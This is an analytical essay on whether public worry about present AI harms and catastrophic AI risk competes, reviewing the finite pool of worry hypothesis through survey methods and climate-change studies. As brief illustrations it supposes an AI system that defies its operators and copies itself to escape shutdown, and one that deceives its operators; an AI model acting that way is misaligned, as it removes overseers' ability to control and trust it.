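# The finite pool of worry and the competition among AI harms for public attention

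## What can compete: attention, worry, priority and action

Artificial intelligence (AI) poses many risks, from fraud with faked video to, according to some, human extinction. Campaigners, researchers and officials who care about one risk often suspect that another is drawing public attention away from it, and those who care about the other risk often suspect the reverse.

Many researchers and ethicists expressed the fear in Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) that talk of human extinction from AI draws concern away from harms that people already suffer. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American the same year that such talk directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

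The opposite fear is that deepfakes, lost jobs and biased decisions use up the concern that people and governments would otherwise have about catastrophe. On this view, a government busy with this year's scandals will not prepare for a disaster that has no victims yet.

*Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, expresses a milder form of the worry about neglected catastrophe. It largely approves of policymakers' shift from existential risks to more urgent ones, but argues that they still need to understand the existential threat.

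Both fears assume that concern is scarce, so that one risk gains it at another's expense. Psychologists call a version of this assumption the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call the fear about extinction talk the distraction hypothesis. If the assumption is wrong, both fears are unfounded. If it is right, either could come true, depending on which risk people hear more about. But "concern" can mean attention, worry, priority or action, and some of these are much scarcer than others.

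### The two groups of harm

Present harms are the ones AI already causes, such as deepfakes, biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Some researchers, including Hoes and Gilardi, call these immediate risks. A typical case is deepfake fraud, in which a clerk joins a video call with what seems to be the finance director and wires the company's money to a thief.

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is its extreme form and includes human extinction. An example would be an AI system that runs much of a country's infrastructure, acts against its operators' instructions, and copies itself to new machines faster than the operators can shut it down.

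Some AI harms are already happening and could also become catastrophic. Criminals already use AI to help break into computer networks, and the same kind of attack on several countries' power grids could kill on a catastrophic scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), puts cyberattacks in the same risk category as weapons and mass harm. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the damage today's models do could scale up, and that the first society-wide dangers may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

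Whether a harm counts as catastrophic also depends on the definition. On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss. A large enough wave of job losses would meet the financial threshold, but it would not qualify under a definition that requires mass death or loss of control. So if a poll finds more worry about cyberattacks, neither camp can cite it as support without knowing which attacks the respondents had in mind.

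### Five meanings of "concern"

Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 315 questionnaires in *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys* and warned that findings that seem to contradict each other may only reflect different kinds of question. The warning also applies to AI, where "the public is concerned" can mean at least five things.

*Attention* is what people read, search for or discuss. Researchers can measure it by counting articles, searches or posts, or by asking people how often they talk about a subject. It is plausibly scarce, because people's time and front-page space are limited.

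*Worry* here means a feeling. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, define the pool in terms of emotional resources, so the feeling is what matters for competition. The European Social Survey measures it by asking "How worried are you about climate change?", with five answers from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried". Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2020) used this question in *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry*. Some psychologists use the word differently. *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale*, for instance, treats worry as a kind of thinking about future events and reserves "anxiety" for the broader state that includes nervousness and bad sleep.

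*Perceived likelihood or severity* is a judgment that people can make without feeling worried. Most people would agree that a large asteroid strike would be dreadful, but they don't worry about one. Hoes and Gilardi asked respondents separately how likely various outcomes of AI were within ten years and how significant the impact would be if they occurred. They split the questions because an earlier item, on what AI "will cause or be capable of causing", might mix the two. Gregersen and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes also treat worry, concern, seriousness and risk as interchangeable. They cite a proposal to arrange such measures in a "hierarchy of concern", with personal worry as the preferred measure for understanding behaviour or support for policy.

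*Priority* is relative because it ranks issues against each other. The political science site Good Authority points out that people have limited time and mental bandwidth, so issues must compete for importance. The polling firm Gallup (2026) asks Americans "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, concluded that answers to this type of question mostly follow how bad a problem looks at the moment. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, found more concern about global warming when they reworded the question. Catastrophic AI risk presumably has a similar disadvantage, because a future disaster is an odd answer to a question about today.

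*Action* is what people and institutions do with their money, votes and laws. It has hard limits, because a donor cannot give the same dollar twice and a legislature sits for only so many days. Surveys measure action indirectly, by asking people what they have done or would do, and Kenny and colleagues caution that some respondents misreport their behaviour to look good. People can tell a pollster they support a law without giving anything up, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would give up to get it.

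Attention and priority can fall while worry stays the same. Suppose a mother is worried about her son's final exams when a pipe bursts in the kitchen. For the next four days she calls plumbers, reads her insurance policy and hardly thinks about the exams. If someone then asked how worried she was about them, she might well give the same answer as the week before. She sensibly gave the exams lower priority because the leak was more urgent. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* draws the same distinction, between a drained capacity for worry and a deliberate decision to put one risk behind another for a while.

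### Rating questions and forced-choice questions

A rating question scores each risk separately, for example from 1 to 10, so all the scores can rise together. Polls that speak of priorities may still work this way. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten US adults think the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Two goals can both reach eight in ten only if respondents are free to endorse both. The weakness of ratings is that respondents can avoid hard choices between risks. Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, traced some of the differences between ratings and rankings to respondents who score everything equally high. This habit also distorts the relation between items. *The Measurement of Values for Children* explains that ratings will correlate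 positively if some people rate most things high and others do not. A correlation between worry about deepfakes and worry about extinction could therefore arise merely because some respondents give most items high scores.

A forced-choice question makes respondents rank the risks or pick a few, so one risk can gain only if another loses. Someone ranking three risks, for example, assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which always add up to 6. Gallup's open question comes close to this, since it asks people to name the most important problem, not to score every problem. The Pew Research Center uses "forced-choice" differently, to mean a yes-or-no answer on each item in a list, which allows a yes to all of them. The question format can change the results a great deal. In New Zealand surveys that Kenny and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of respondents say that individuals have a responsibility to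 act on climate change, while fewer than a fifth consider individuals the most responsible.

Suppose a man rates his worry about deepfakes at 7 out of 10 and his worry about extinction at 5. After a week of alarming headlines, his worry about extinction rises to 8 and his worry about deepfakes stays at 7. Rating questions would show that neither worry fell, but a ranking question would show deepfakes slipping from first place to second, and a careless reader would conclude that the headlines had made him care less about deepfakes.

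Some measures reintroduce competition by converting ratings into relative scores. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) describes a "relative worry index", which divides a score for how often people worry about climate change by a score for how often they worry about seven other matters, such as money and relationships. The index falls when the other worries grow, even if worry about the climate stays the same. Subtracting each person's average from all their ratings, a common way to correct for a tendency to score everything high, has a similar side effect, because each person's adjusted scores must average zero.

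The choice between ratings and rankings matters for studying competition because the two formats differ in how one item moves when another does. It matters much less for finding out which risk comes top. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ratings with rankings of valued qualities and judged the overall orders similar.

### Change in one person and differences between people

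Within-person change is change in the same individual over time, and it can run in the opposite direction from differences between individuals. *Ecological fallacy* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025) illustrates this with typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are better typists, yet any one of them makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. Worry could behave the same way. Anxious people may worry more than calm people about both deepfakes and extinction, while in each person a surge of worry about one reduces worry about the other. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* (Naefgen and Gaschler, 2022) describes a test based on within-person change. If two activities draw on one limited resource, they should correlate negatively within a person over time, and if something shared drives both, they should correlate positively. The test was meant for mental tasks, so it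 applies to worry only by analogy, and it requires a resource that stays roughly fixed during the study.

Opinion trends are easy to misread for the same reason. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023, and 61% were in 2026. Unless the same people answered both times, those figures don't show how any individual changed, and some people may have started or stopped calling themselves liberal in between. A randomised experiment solves part of the problem. If chance alone decides who reads the extinction headlines, the difference between readers' and non-readers' answers estimates the average change that the headlines cause, though it doesn't show whether some people moved in opposite directions.

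### What crowding out and priming would look like

Crowding out occurs when one risk gets less attention, worry, priority or action because another gets more. To test for it in worry, a researcher could ask the same people to rate their worry about each risk before and after a burst of extinction headlines. Their worry about extinction would rise and their worry about deepfakes would fall, while a similar group that missed the headlines would show no such fall. Crowding out of attention would appear as fewer articles or searches about biased algorithms in the weeks when extinction fills the news. Crowding out of action would appear as donors or legislators moving money or time from one cause to the other. A lower rank in a forced-choice question counts as crowding out of priority, but the question format almost guarantees it when another risk moves up, and it isn't evidence that worry fell.

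Priming is a rise in concern about one risk caused by attention to another. If priming occurs, people who have just read about deepfakes will rate a loss of human control over AI as more worrying, or more likely, than people who have read nothing. Even a ranking can show priming if it includes enough other issues, because deepfakes and catastrophic AI risk can both move above issues such as inflation, crime and health care.

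Both definitions include the word "caused" because worry and attention can also change for other reasons. The release of a powerful new model may alarm people about everything AI does, so that two worries rise on the same day without either causing the other. Coverage of election deepfakes shrinks once the election is over, whatever happens to talk of extinction. Survey scales can also hide an effect. A respondent who already rates their worry about deepfakes 10 out of 10 can't give a higher rating, so the scale can register crowding out but not priming. Both effects could also occur in one reader, since a headline might leave them more worried about AI of every kind, including deepfakes, and they might still spend the whole evening reading about extinction.

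## The finite pool of worry and the rival idea that worry spreads

The finite pool of worry became known through climate change research, and the study later writers cite for it had 14 participants, all farmers in Argentina. The rival claim is that alarm about one risk makes people more worried about others, sometimes including unrelated ones. Psychologists call this affect generalisation, "affect" being their word for feeling or mood. If someone reads a frightening article about AI, their other worries should shrink according to the finite pool hypothesis and grow according to affect generalisation.

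### The argument and its premises

The argument for a finite pool has three premises:

1. Worry draws on a resource of which each person has a limited supply.
2. People are already using most of that supply.
3. A new threat uses some of it too.

The conclusion is that worry about other threats falls. Suppose a woman worries about her rent, her father's health and fake videos of her that a stranger posted online. She then reads that AI systems may escape human control, and the article frightens her. If the premises are true, she will worry less about the rent, her father or the videos, even though none of those problems has improved.

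The first premise is plausible, but it doesn't establish much by itself, because someone with plenty of the resource left can take on a new worry and keep all the old ones. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is also the hardest to check because nobody knows how to measure how much worry a person has left. The third premise fails when people accept that a threat is serious without feeling anything about it, as most of us do with asteroids.

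The finite pool of worry depends on an unstated assumption that a new worry takes its share from old worries and not from something else. A woman worried about her rent might respond to a new worry by lying awake for an extra hour, or by no longer listening in meetings, and go on worrying about her rent as much as before.

### A strict form and a loose form

On a strict reading of the finite pool of worry, a person's total worry is constant. If a new threat takes up 4 points of worry, the old ones must lose 4 points between them. When a threat disappears, the remaining worries must grow by the same total amount. A student who has just passed an important exam would have to start worrying more about something else, such as money. Some people are like that, but it is hard to believe that everyone is.

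On a loose reading, worry has a limit, but people can be well below it, and worries compete only when the total comes close. Say the woman's limit is 30 points and her total is 24. A new worry of 4 points brings her to 28 and displaces nothing, but one of 9 points would bring her to 33, so her other worries have to shrink by a total of 3.

One well-measured rise in a person's total worry would refute the strict form, but total worry is hard to measure. The researcher would have to ask about everything the person worries about, since the total of four worries can rise while a fifth, unmeasured worry falls. A point would also have to mean the same amount of worry on every scale, and a rise from 4 to 5 in worry about the rent may not equal a rise from 8 to 9 in worry about a father's health.

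The loose form is harder to refute. When other worries fail to fall, its defenders can reply that people had not reached their limit, and unless they say beforehand where that limit lies, no such result can count against them. But the loose form does predict that a new threat will displace other worries more in people who are already very worried than in calm people, because the very worried are closer to their limit. A large study that found no such difference would be strong evidence against it. Questionnaire results could still mislead, because ratings that can't go any higher on the scale look the same as worry that has reached its limit.

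### Where the idea came from

Much of the early history comes from the psychologist Elke Weber's work on farmers and the climate. In *Perception and expectation of climate change* (1998), she called farmers' perceptions, judgments and actions crucial to how climate change would ultimately affect agriculture. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she asked why global warming frightened people so little. She answered that people take precautions against things that worry them, and that their worry comes much more from personal experience and vivid associations than from statistics. Most people at the time knew of global warming through statistics.

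Weber broadly agreed that campaigners should make the consequences of warming more vivid, but she warned of a side effect. When worry about one risk rises, she wrote, concern about others goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She advised scientists and policymakers to consider together all the risks that they wanted the public to keep in mind.

Weber cited Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer's *Preferences for Separating or Combining Events* (1991), from the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, as her source for the side effect. But that article addresses a different question, according to *Patricia W. Linville*, Duke University's list of Linville's publications. It concerns whether people would rather have emotionally powerful events together or apart, such as whether an academic would prefer to have two manuscripts rejected on the same day or on different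 days.

Linville and Fischer explain such preferences with the renewable resources model. *Preference for Combining or Separating Events in Human and Avatar Decisions* (Roelofsma and Versteeg, 2012) summarises it as the idea that people have limited emotional resources and therefore generally like to spread events over time. If both rejections arrive on Monday, the academic has to face the second with whatever emotional resources remain after the first, whereas a fortnight's gap would give those resources time to recover.

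Roelofsma and Versteeg repeated the original choice problems, some about gains and some about losses. In half of the design, digital avatars stood in for the participants, on the theory that this would relieve the strain on their emotional resources. People without avatars showed the same preferences as in 1991, and people with avatars were more willing to have events happen together. These results give the model some experimental support as an account of how people like to time good and bad news.

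People's choices between two schedules are poor evidence for the finite pool of worry. They show what people expect to find hard, but not whether worry about one risk falls when another appears. A rejection letter is also bad news that has already arrived, whereas people worry about things that may never happen. And if the resource does renew itself, any competition should be temporary, so the woman's worry about her rent would dip for a few days and then return.

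If the resource is what people use to cope with bad events, then someone exhausted by one threat should cope worse with the next and presumably worry about it more. The model would then predict that worries pile up, which is nearly the opposite of what Weber cited it for.

### Fourteen farmers and a dry forecast

Weber's more direct evidence came from the Pampas, the Argentine plains that supply much of the world's wheat and oilseed. *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) describes a planning exercise from September 2002 with 14 members of a farmers' association. The association members in the project were mostly men with some university education, and their farms averaged about 2,400 hectares.

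Each farmer received maps and descriptions of two pieces of land with six plots each, along with the plots' planting history and likely crop prices. The farmers decided what to grow on every plot in the coming season. They also rated, from 0 ("not at all worried") to 10 ("extremely worried"), how worried they were about weather and climate, the prices of inputs such as seed and fertiliser, crop prices at harvest, and the political situation and its effects on matters such as taxes.

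Then they read a seasonal forecast of La Niña, a cooling of the tropical Pacific that tends to bring dry springs to the Pampas, and repeated the exercise. Nothing else in the scenario changed. The average ratings were as follows, where p is the probability of a change at least this large if there were no real change.

| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
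| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 | below 0.10 |
| Climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 | below 0.05 |
| Input prices | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 | below 0.05 |
| Crop prices | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 | not significant |
| All four together | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 | not tested |

Hansen and colleagues based their case on the first two rows. Worry about the climate rose, as expected after a forecast of drought, and worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. They called this "some evidence" of a finite pool.

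The third row does not fit that reading well. Worry about input prices rose twice as much as worry about the climate, though the scenario gave the farmers no news about input prices either. Weber's 2006 account of the study listed all four worries but gave the changes only for climate and politics, so her readers could not have known that worry about input prices had risen by more than either of those had changed.

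The strict form fails on these figures. The two worries that supposedly traded places add up to 16.5 points after the forecast, slightly more than the 16.1 before it, and all four worries add up to 2.4 points more. There is no evidence that the farmers stopped worrying about their health or their children, which could have offset the increase.

The loose form of the finite-pool idea fits these results, but it would fit any results in which some worry fell. Its defenders could say that the forecast created 2.9 points of new worry (0.9 about the climate, 1.8 about input prices and 0.2 about crop prices), that the farmers had room for only 2.4, and that worry about politics therefore had to fall by 0.5.

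The fall in political worry may be due to chance. Its p-value is below 0.10 but above the usual threshold of 0.05. The forecast was meant to change the climate rating, but there were three other ratings. If it affected none of the three, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 27% chance of at least one p-value below 0.10.

The other evidence is that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. A habit of scoring everything high can't have produced this result, because it pushes correlations upwards.

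But 14 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around −0.50, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about −0.81 to +0.04, so the true relationship could be a very strong trade-off or nothing at all. The second correlation doesn't independently confirm the first, because both come from the same 14 farmers.

These correlations also describe differences between farmers, whereas the hypothesis is about change within each farmer. Even if worry had no limit, a farmer whose fields often flood could have good reason to put weather first, and one with a large tax bill to put politics first. It would be more useful to know the correlation between the changes, which would show whether political worry fell most in the farmers whose climate worry rose most. Hansen and colleagues give average changes, which can't show this.

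Another problem is that the forecast always came second, so its effects can't be separated from the effects of answering the same questions again. Argentina was in a severe economic crisis in 2002, and the farmers may well have arrived worried about politics and thought about it less after a long time choosing maize hybrids. Reversing the order for half of them would not have solved the problem, because farmers who saw the forecast first could not then forget it. The study needed a control group that did the exercise twice and never saw the forecast. If political worry had dropped by half a point in that group too, the forecast could not have been the cause.

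The same questionnaire offers a small hint about attention. The farmers rated how much attention they expected to give to four kinds of farm decision. After the forecast, one of these ratings rose and none fell.

### How the claim grew

Hansen and colleagues wrote that concern about other risks "oftentimes" goes down, which sounds more like the loose form than the strict one. Later accounts were less careful. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, cited the farmers as evidence for a finite pool of worry, then stated as a general rule that worry about other risks decreases as concern about one type increases. It also suggested that war, hunger, disease and terrorism might overshadow climate change in people's minds. That may be so, but a study of 14 farmers and a weather forecast is too little evidence to establish it.

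Weber also gave the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Americans became more concerned about terrorism afterward, and this seemed to her to have reduced their concern about environmental degradation and restrictions of civil liberties. She gave no figures. Even if both concerns did fall, a limited capacity for worry is only one possible reason. Many Americans may have changed their opinion about civil liberties and decided to accept some loss of liberty for the sake of safety. The environment may have become a lower priority for a while, like the son's exams in the week of the burst pipe, without anyone worrying less about it.

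### Reading about one death and fearing everything

More than twenty years before the farmers saw their forecast, two Stanford psychologists found something close to the reverse. In *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, Tversky and Johnson (1981) gave people a newspaper-style account of one person's death and told them the study was about newspaper reporting. The stories were graphic but gave no information about how common that kind of death was. They left readers much more depressed than a control group that had not read them. Later, in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, the readers estimated how many people die of various causes.

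A perfectly logical reader would have given the same estimates as before, having learned nothing relevant. Tversky and Johnson distinguished three ways real readers might depart from this. In local generalisation, a story about leukaemia would raise estimates only for leukaemia. In gradient generalisation, it would also raise estimates for similar diseases, such as lung and stomach cancer, but not for plane crashes. In global generalisation, it would raise estimates for every risk.

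They designed the first two studies to detect the local and gradient kinds, but found the global kind. Whatever the topic of the story, readers' estimates for all the causes of death were about 40% higher than the control group's. So if someone in the control group put tornado deaths at 500, a typical reader of the leukaemia story might have said 700.

In the third study, Tversky and Johnson added nonfatal misfortunes, such as bankruptcy and divorce, and the estimates for these rose too. They also had some people read a story in which unpleasant things happen to the main character but there is no death or danger. It produced almost the same pattern as the stories about death. They concluded that a bad mood was enough to raise the estimates, whatever had caused it. In 1983 they published the research in full as *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, where they reported that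 a happy story lowered all the estimates.

This is better evidence than the farmers' ratings in at least one respect, because there was a control group. But Tversky and Johnson asked how often bad events happen, which is a judgment of likelihood, and the finite pool is a hypothesis about feelings. *Risk as feelings* (2001), a review that Weber co-wrote, presents evidence that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it. A believer in the finite pool could therefore accept all of Tversky and Johnson's results. Still, it would be a little odd if a change of mood made every danger seem more common but left people less worried about most of them.

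Another possible weakness is that the readers estimated only bad things, such as leukaemia, tornadoes, bankruptcy and divorce. Sad readers may have just written down larger numbers, rather than seen the world as more dangerous. Asking them to estimate something harmless as well, such as the number of weddings in a year, would help to rule this out. The readers also made their estimates in the same session as the stories, or soon after, whereas campaigners care about the finite pool mainly for what it might do over weeks and months.

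### Why worry might compete, and why it might spread

Several mechanisms could explain a finite pool of worry, and their predictions differ. The most literal is emotional fatigue, in which a person who has spent days afraid of one thing has less fear left for another. This effect should build up with long exposure and wear off with rest.

Another candidate is working memory, the small mental store that holds what someone is currently thinking about. Hansen and colleagues mention its limits, but to explain why farmers might focus on concrete goals such as high yields and lose sight of overall profit. The idea extends easily to worry, since people can't actively worry about something that isn't on their minds, and a new threat pushes older ones out.

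This mechanism has trouble explaining the farmers' ratings, because asking people how worried they are about politics puts politics back into their working memory. This crowding should affect what people think about unprompted much more than their answers to a direct question. The mechanism therefore fits the weaker hypothesis of a finite pool of attention better than it fits a finite pool of worry.

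The farmers might also have lowered their ratings for politics without running short of worry. A farmer who has just read about a coming drought may rate politics 8 instead of his earlier 9 because it seems less terrible by comparison. He could feel the same about politics as before and have changed only his standard for a 9.

Mood is the mechanism with the best evidence for the idea that worry spreads. If mood is the cause, all worries should rise together, however unrelated they are, and fall again when the mood lifts. The farmers don't fit this pattern well, because a gloomy forecast should have made them gloomier about politics too.

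These findings fit better with the idea that worry spreads between dangers that people think share a cause. A farmer who expects a poor harvest will have less money for next year's seed and fertiliser, so the price of these inputs matters more. That would explain why worry about input prices rose so steeply while political worry did not rise at all. With AI, an article about a system that deceived its operators might raise worry about both fraud and loss of human control, because deception can contribute to both. It would add little to worry about biased hiring software, which can do harm without deceiving anyone.

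If worry spreads between risks because they share causes, it should rise more for related risks than for unrelated ones, a pattern known as gradient generalisation. Tversky and Johnson looked for this pattern and did not find it. But their stories carried almost no information, and a sad account of one patient's death gives readers no reason to think that leukaemia and lung cancer share a cause. An article that explained why several risks are connected might well produce a gradient.

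### When both could be true

Worries might spread in some people and compete in others. Under the loose form of the finite pool idea, people far from their limit can take on as much new worry as their mood prompts, and only those close to it have to worry less about something else. After reading a frightening article about AI, the same woman might worry more about everything if her month has been quiet, but forget about the rent if her father is in hospital.

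The two effects could also occur in one person at the same time and offset each other. For example, an article about extinction might put readers in a bad mood, which raises their worry about deepfakes by 0.6 points, and also use up some limited resource, which lowers it by 0.6. Their average worry would not change, and a researcher might conclude that neither effect existed.

An experiment with three groups could distinguish between the two ideas. The first group reads about a threat, the second reads something just as sad that contains no threat, and the third reads something neutral. Suppose their average worry about an unrelated risk afterwards is 5.4, 5.8 and 5.0. Sadness alone would then have raised worry by 0.8 points, and the threat would have lowered it by 0.4. A researcher who compared only the first and third groups would see a rise of 0.4 and conclude that the finite pool was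 refuted, even though the finite pool effect had halved the effect of sadness.

Tversky and Johnson's third study came close to this design, and its result is evidence against the finite pool. If threat used up a limited capacity for worry and sadness did not, the stories about death should have raised the other estimates less than the sad story without danger did. The two kinds of story had almost identical effects. This comparison is only suggestive, because the participants estimated frequencies and did not report their worry. A stranger's death in a newspaper is also a small threat, which would leave most people far from any limit on their worry. The recessions, pandemics and wars used in later population studies should bring people much closer to one.

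## Tests during the financial crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine

Researchers can't start a war or a recession to see how it affects people's other worries, so they study crises that happen anyway, which social scientists call natural experiments. This works best when the crisis is unrelated to what people thought about other risks beforehand. The spread of the coronavirus in 2020, for example, had nothing to do with how much the British worried about climate change, so if that worry had collapsed that spring, the pandemic would have been the likely cause.

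Other causes would still have been possible, because a crisis changes many things at once. The pandemic put people out of work, stopped street protests, cleared the air over cities and took over the news. Any of these could change what people say about the climate without using up a limited capacity for worry. The pandemic also affected almost everyone, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers partly get around this by comparing days with many deaths to days with few, or people whose lives changed a lot to people whose lives changed little. Nearly all these studies concern climate change, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

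### The recession after 2008

The recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis was a much larger test of the finite pool of worry than the one with 14 farmers and a weather forecast. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) report in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* that Lorraine Whitmarsh (2011) and Elke Weber (2010) both found that the recession displaced concern about climate change. This showed up as doubt about whether climate change was real or serious.

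The finite pool of worry predicts that other concerns will leave people less worried about climate change, which is not quite the same as doubting it. Someone with no worry to spare can still believe that the planet is warming. A man who fears for his job at a refinery has a motive to hope that the scientists are wrong, and he would still have that motive if his capacity for worry were unlimited.

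Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, examined more than thirty years of opinion data and attributed most of the decline in Americans' belief in climate change after 2008 to economic insecurity. They also found that concern dropped more in European countries where unemployment rose more. The countries where it rose less serve as a rough control group. A disappointing climate summit might lower concern all over Europe, but there is no obvious reason it would lower it most where people are losing their jobs. Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, found a similar pattern in attention, with Americans searching Google less for "global warming" when unemployment rose in their state.

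But opinion surveys like these usually question different people each time, so they can't show how any individual changed. The finite pool hypothesis requires that the same people who started worrying about money stopped worrying about the climate, and they may not be the same people. Other events in those years could also have reduced concern about the climate. In November 2009, for instance, hackers published emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics presented them as proof of fraud.

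*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) reports that studies following the same individuals have typically found no effect of economic downturns. An analysis of a large American panel survey in *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) may reconcile the two sets of results. Economic conditions had a meaningful effect on climate beliefs and concern only among people in the labour force, who have the most to gain or lose from the state of the economy.

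This fits the example of the refinery worker better than it fits a finite pool of worry. Pensioners also worry during a recession about their savings and their children's jobs, so a shortage of emotional resources should have reduced their concern about the climate too.

### Two British panels with opposite headlines

Whitmarsh returned to the question during the pandemic as a co-author of the study by Evensen and colleagues. They surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into a fairly strict lockdown. This group was 67% of the people who had answered the first survey.

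Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four items, and the averages for three of them did not change significantly. The fourth, about how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in ten lowering their answer by a point. In the recession, displacement had taken the form of doubt about climate change, but this time doubt fell slightly. For example, respondents agreed a little less that claims about human influence on the climate are exaggerated.

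Evensen and colleagues also asked which was the bigger threat to the future, COVID-19 or climate change. For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% chose climate change. The words "to the future" probably led more people to choose climate change, since many expected the pandemic to end.

The study's biggest weakness is that it measured beliefs about seriousness rather than feelings of worry. Evensen and colleagues call for measures based more on emotion.

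A lot of climate news also came out in the 14 months between the surveys, including school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires. This news could have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it, hiding the pandemic's effect. Evensen and colleagues doubt that it did, partly because respondents who had heard of these events did not change their ratings of seriousness any differently from those who hadn't. But if neither the fires nor the pandemic moved the ratings, the questions may have measured a settled opinion that hardly responds to anything. Such questions are poor at detecting a fall in worry, which weakens the study's main result.

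Beiser-McGrath also followed British respondents, from November 2019 into June 2020, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. One question asked respondents to place their priorities on a scale from 0 (entirely economic growth) to 10 (entirely the environment). They moved about a quarter of a point towards growth compared with their own earlier answers. The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by 0.8 percentage points. Both changes are small, but with more than 60,000 answers to each question, they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

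The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Beiser-McGrath calls the result a decline in "concern", but both questions in that study are about priority, which can fall while worry stays the same.

The details support this reading. People who went from being relaxed about their living costs before the pandemic to being very worried about them afterwards moved strongly towards growth. Left-wing respondents were the most likely to stop naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue, though this may be partly arithmetic, because people can only stop naming an issue if they named it before.

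People elsewhere also gave climate change and the environment lower priority during these crises. In the United States, the share of people who told Gallup that climate change was the country's most important problem fell from 5% in December 2019 to 2% after the pandemic began, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2020). *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization?* describes a notable fall in the priority of the environment in Finland and across Europe between 2019 and 2023, especially during the first wave of COVID-19 and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Although the study followed the same Finns over several years, it describes the cause as too hard to establish.

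### An experiment within the crisis

In April 2020, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to a short survey about either the coronavirus or climate change, which allowed stronger conclusions about cause. For 800 of them, the last question listed six kinds of research the government might fund, three for each threat, and they could tick as many as they liked.

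| Average number ticked, out of 3 | After the coronavirus survey | After the climate survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research | 0.61 | 1.00 |

People who had just answered questions about the coronavirus ticked about 40% fewer kinds of climate research than people who had just answered questions about the climate. Bostrom and colleagues take this as support for a limited "worry budget". But they had no group that answered the last question without thinking about either threat first, so the results don't show whether thinking about the virus lowered support for climate research, which would be crowding out, or thinking about the climate raised it. If people who had thought about neither threat would have ticked 0.61 kinds of climate research on average, the table would look exactly the same without any crowding out.

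People who supported more pandemic research also tended to support more climate research, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjustment for political views. This is some evidence that people who worry about one threat often worry about the other, but a general tendency to tick more boxes would also produce a positive correlation.

### Attention fell

The evidence for competition is much stronger when researchers measure attention. In the year before March 2020, 0.145% of the UK tweets that Evensen and colleagues collected contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, the share fell to 0.064%. The highest monthly share in that period was below the lowest in the earlier one.

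People must have been tweeting less about the climate than they otherwise would have, because the extra tweets about the pandemic were too few to explain the fall in the climate's share of tweets. Tweets with the word "covid" made up about 1.5% of the total, and if people had simply added them to their usual tweets, the climate share would have fallen only from 0.145% to 0.143%. Even if ten times as many tweets were about the pandemic in some way, it would have fallen only to about 0.123%.

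The fall was steeper on Facebook. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) analysed all the links that American users shared between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, so people could still pay attention to the climate during the pandemic.

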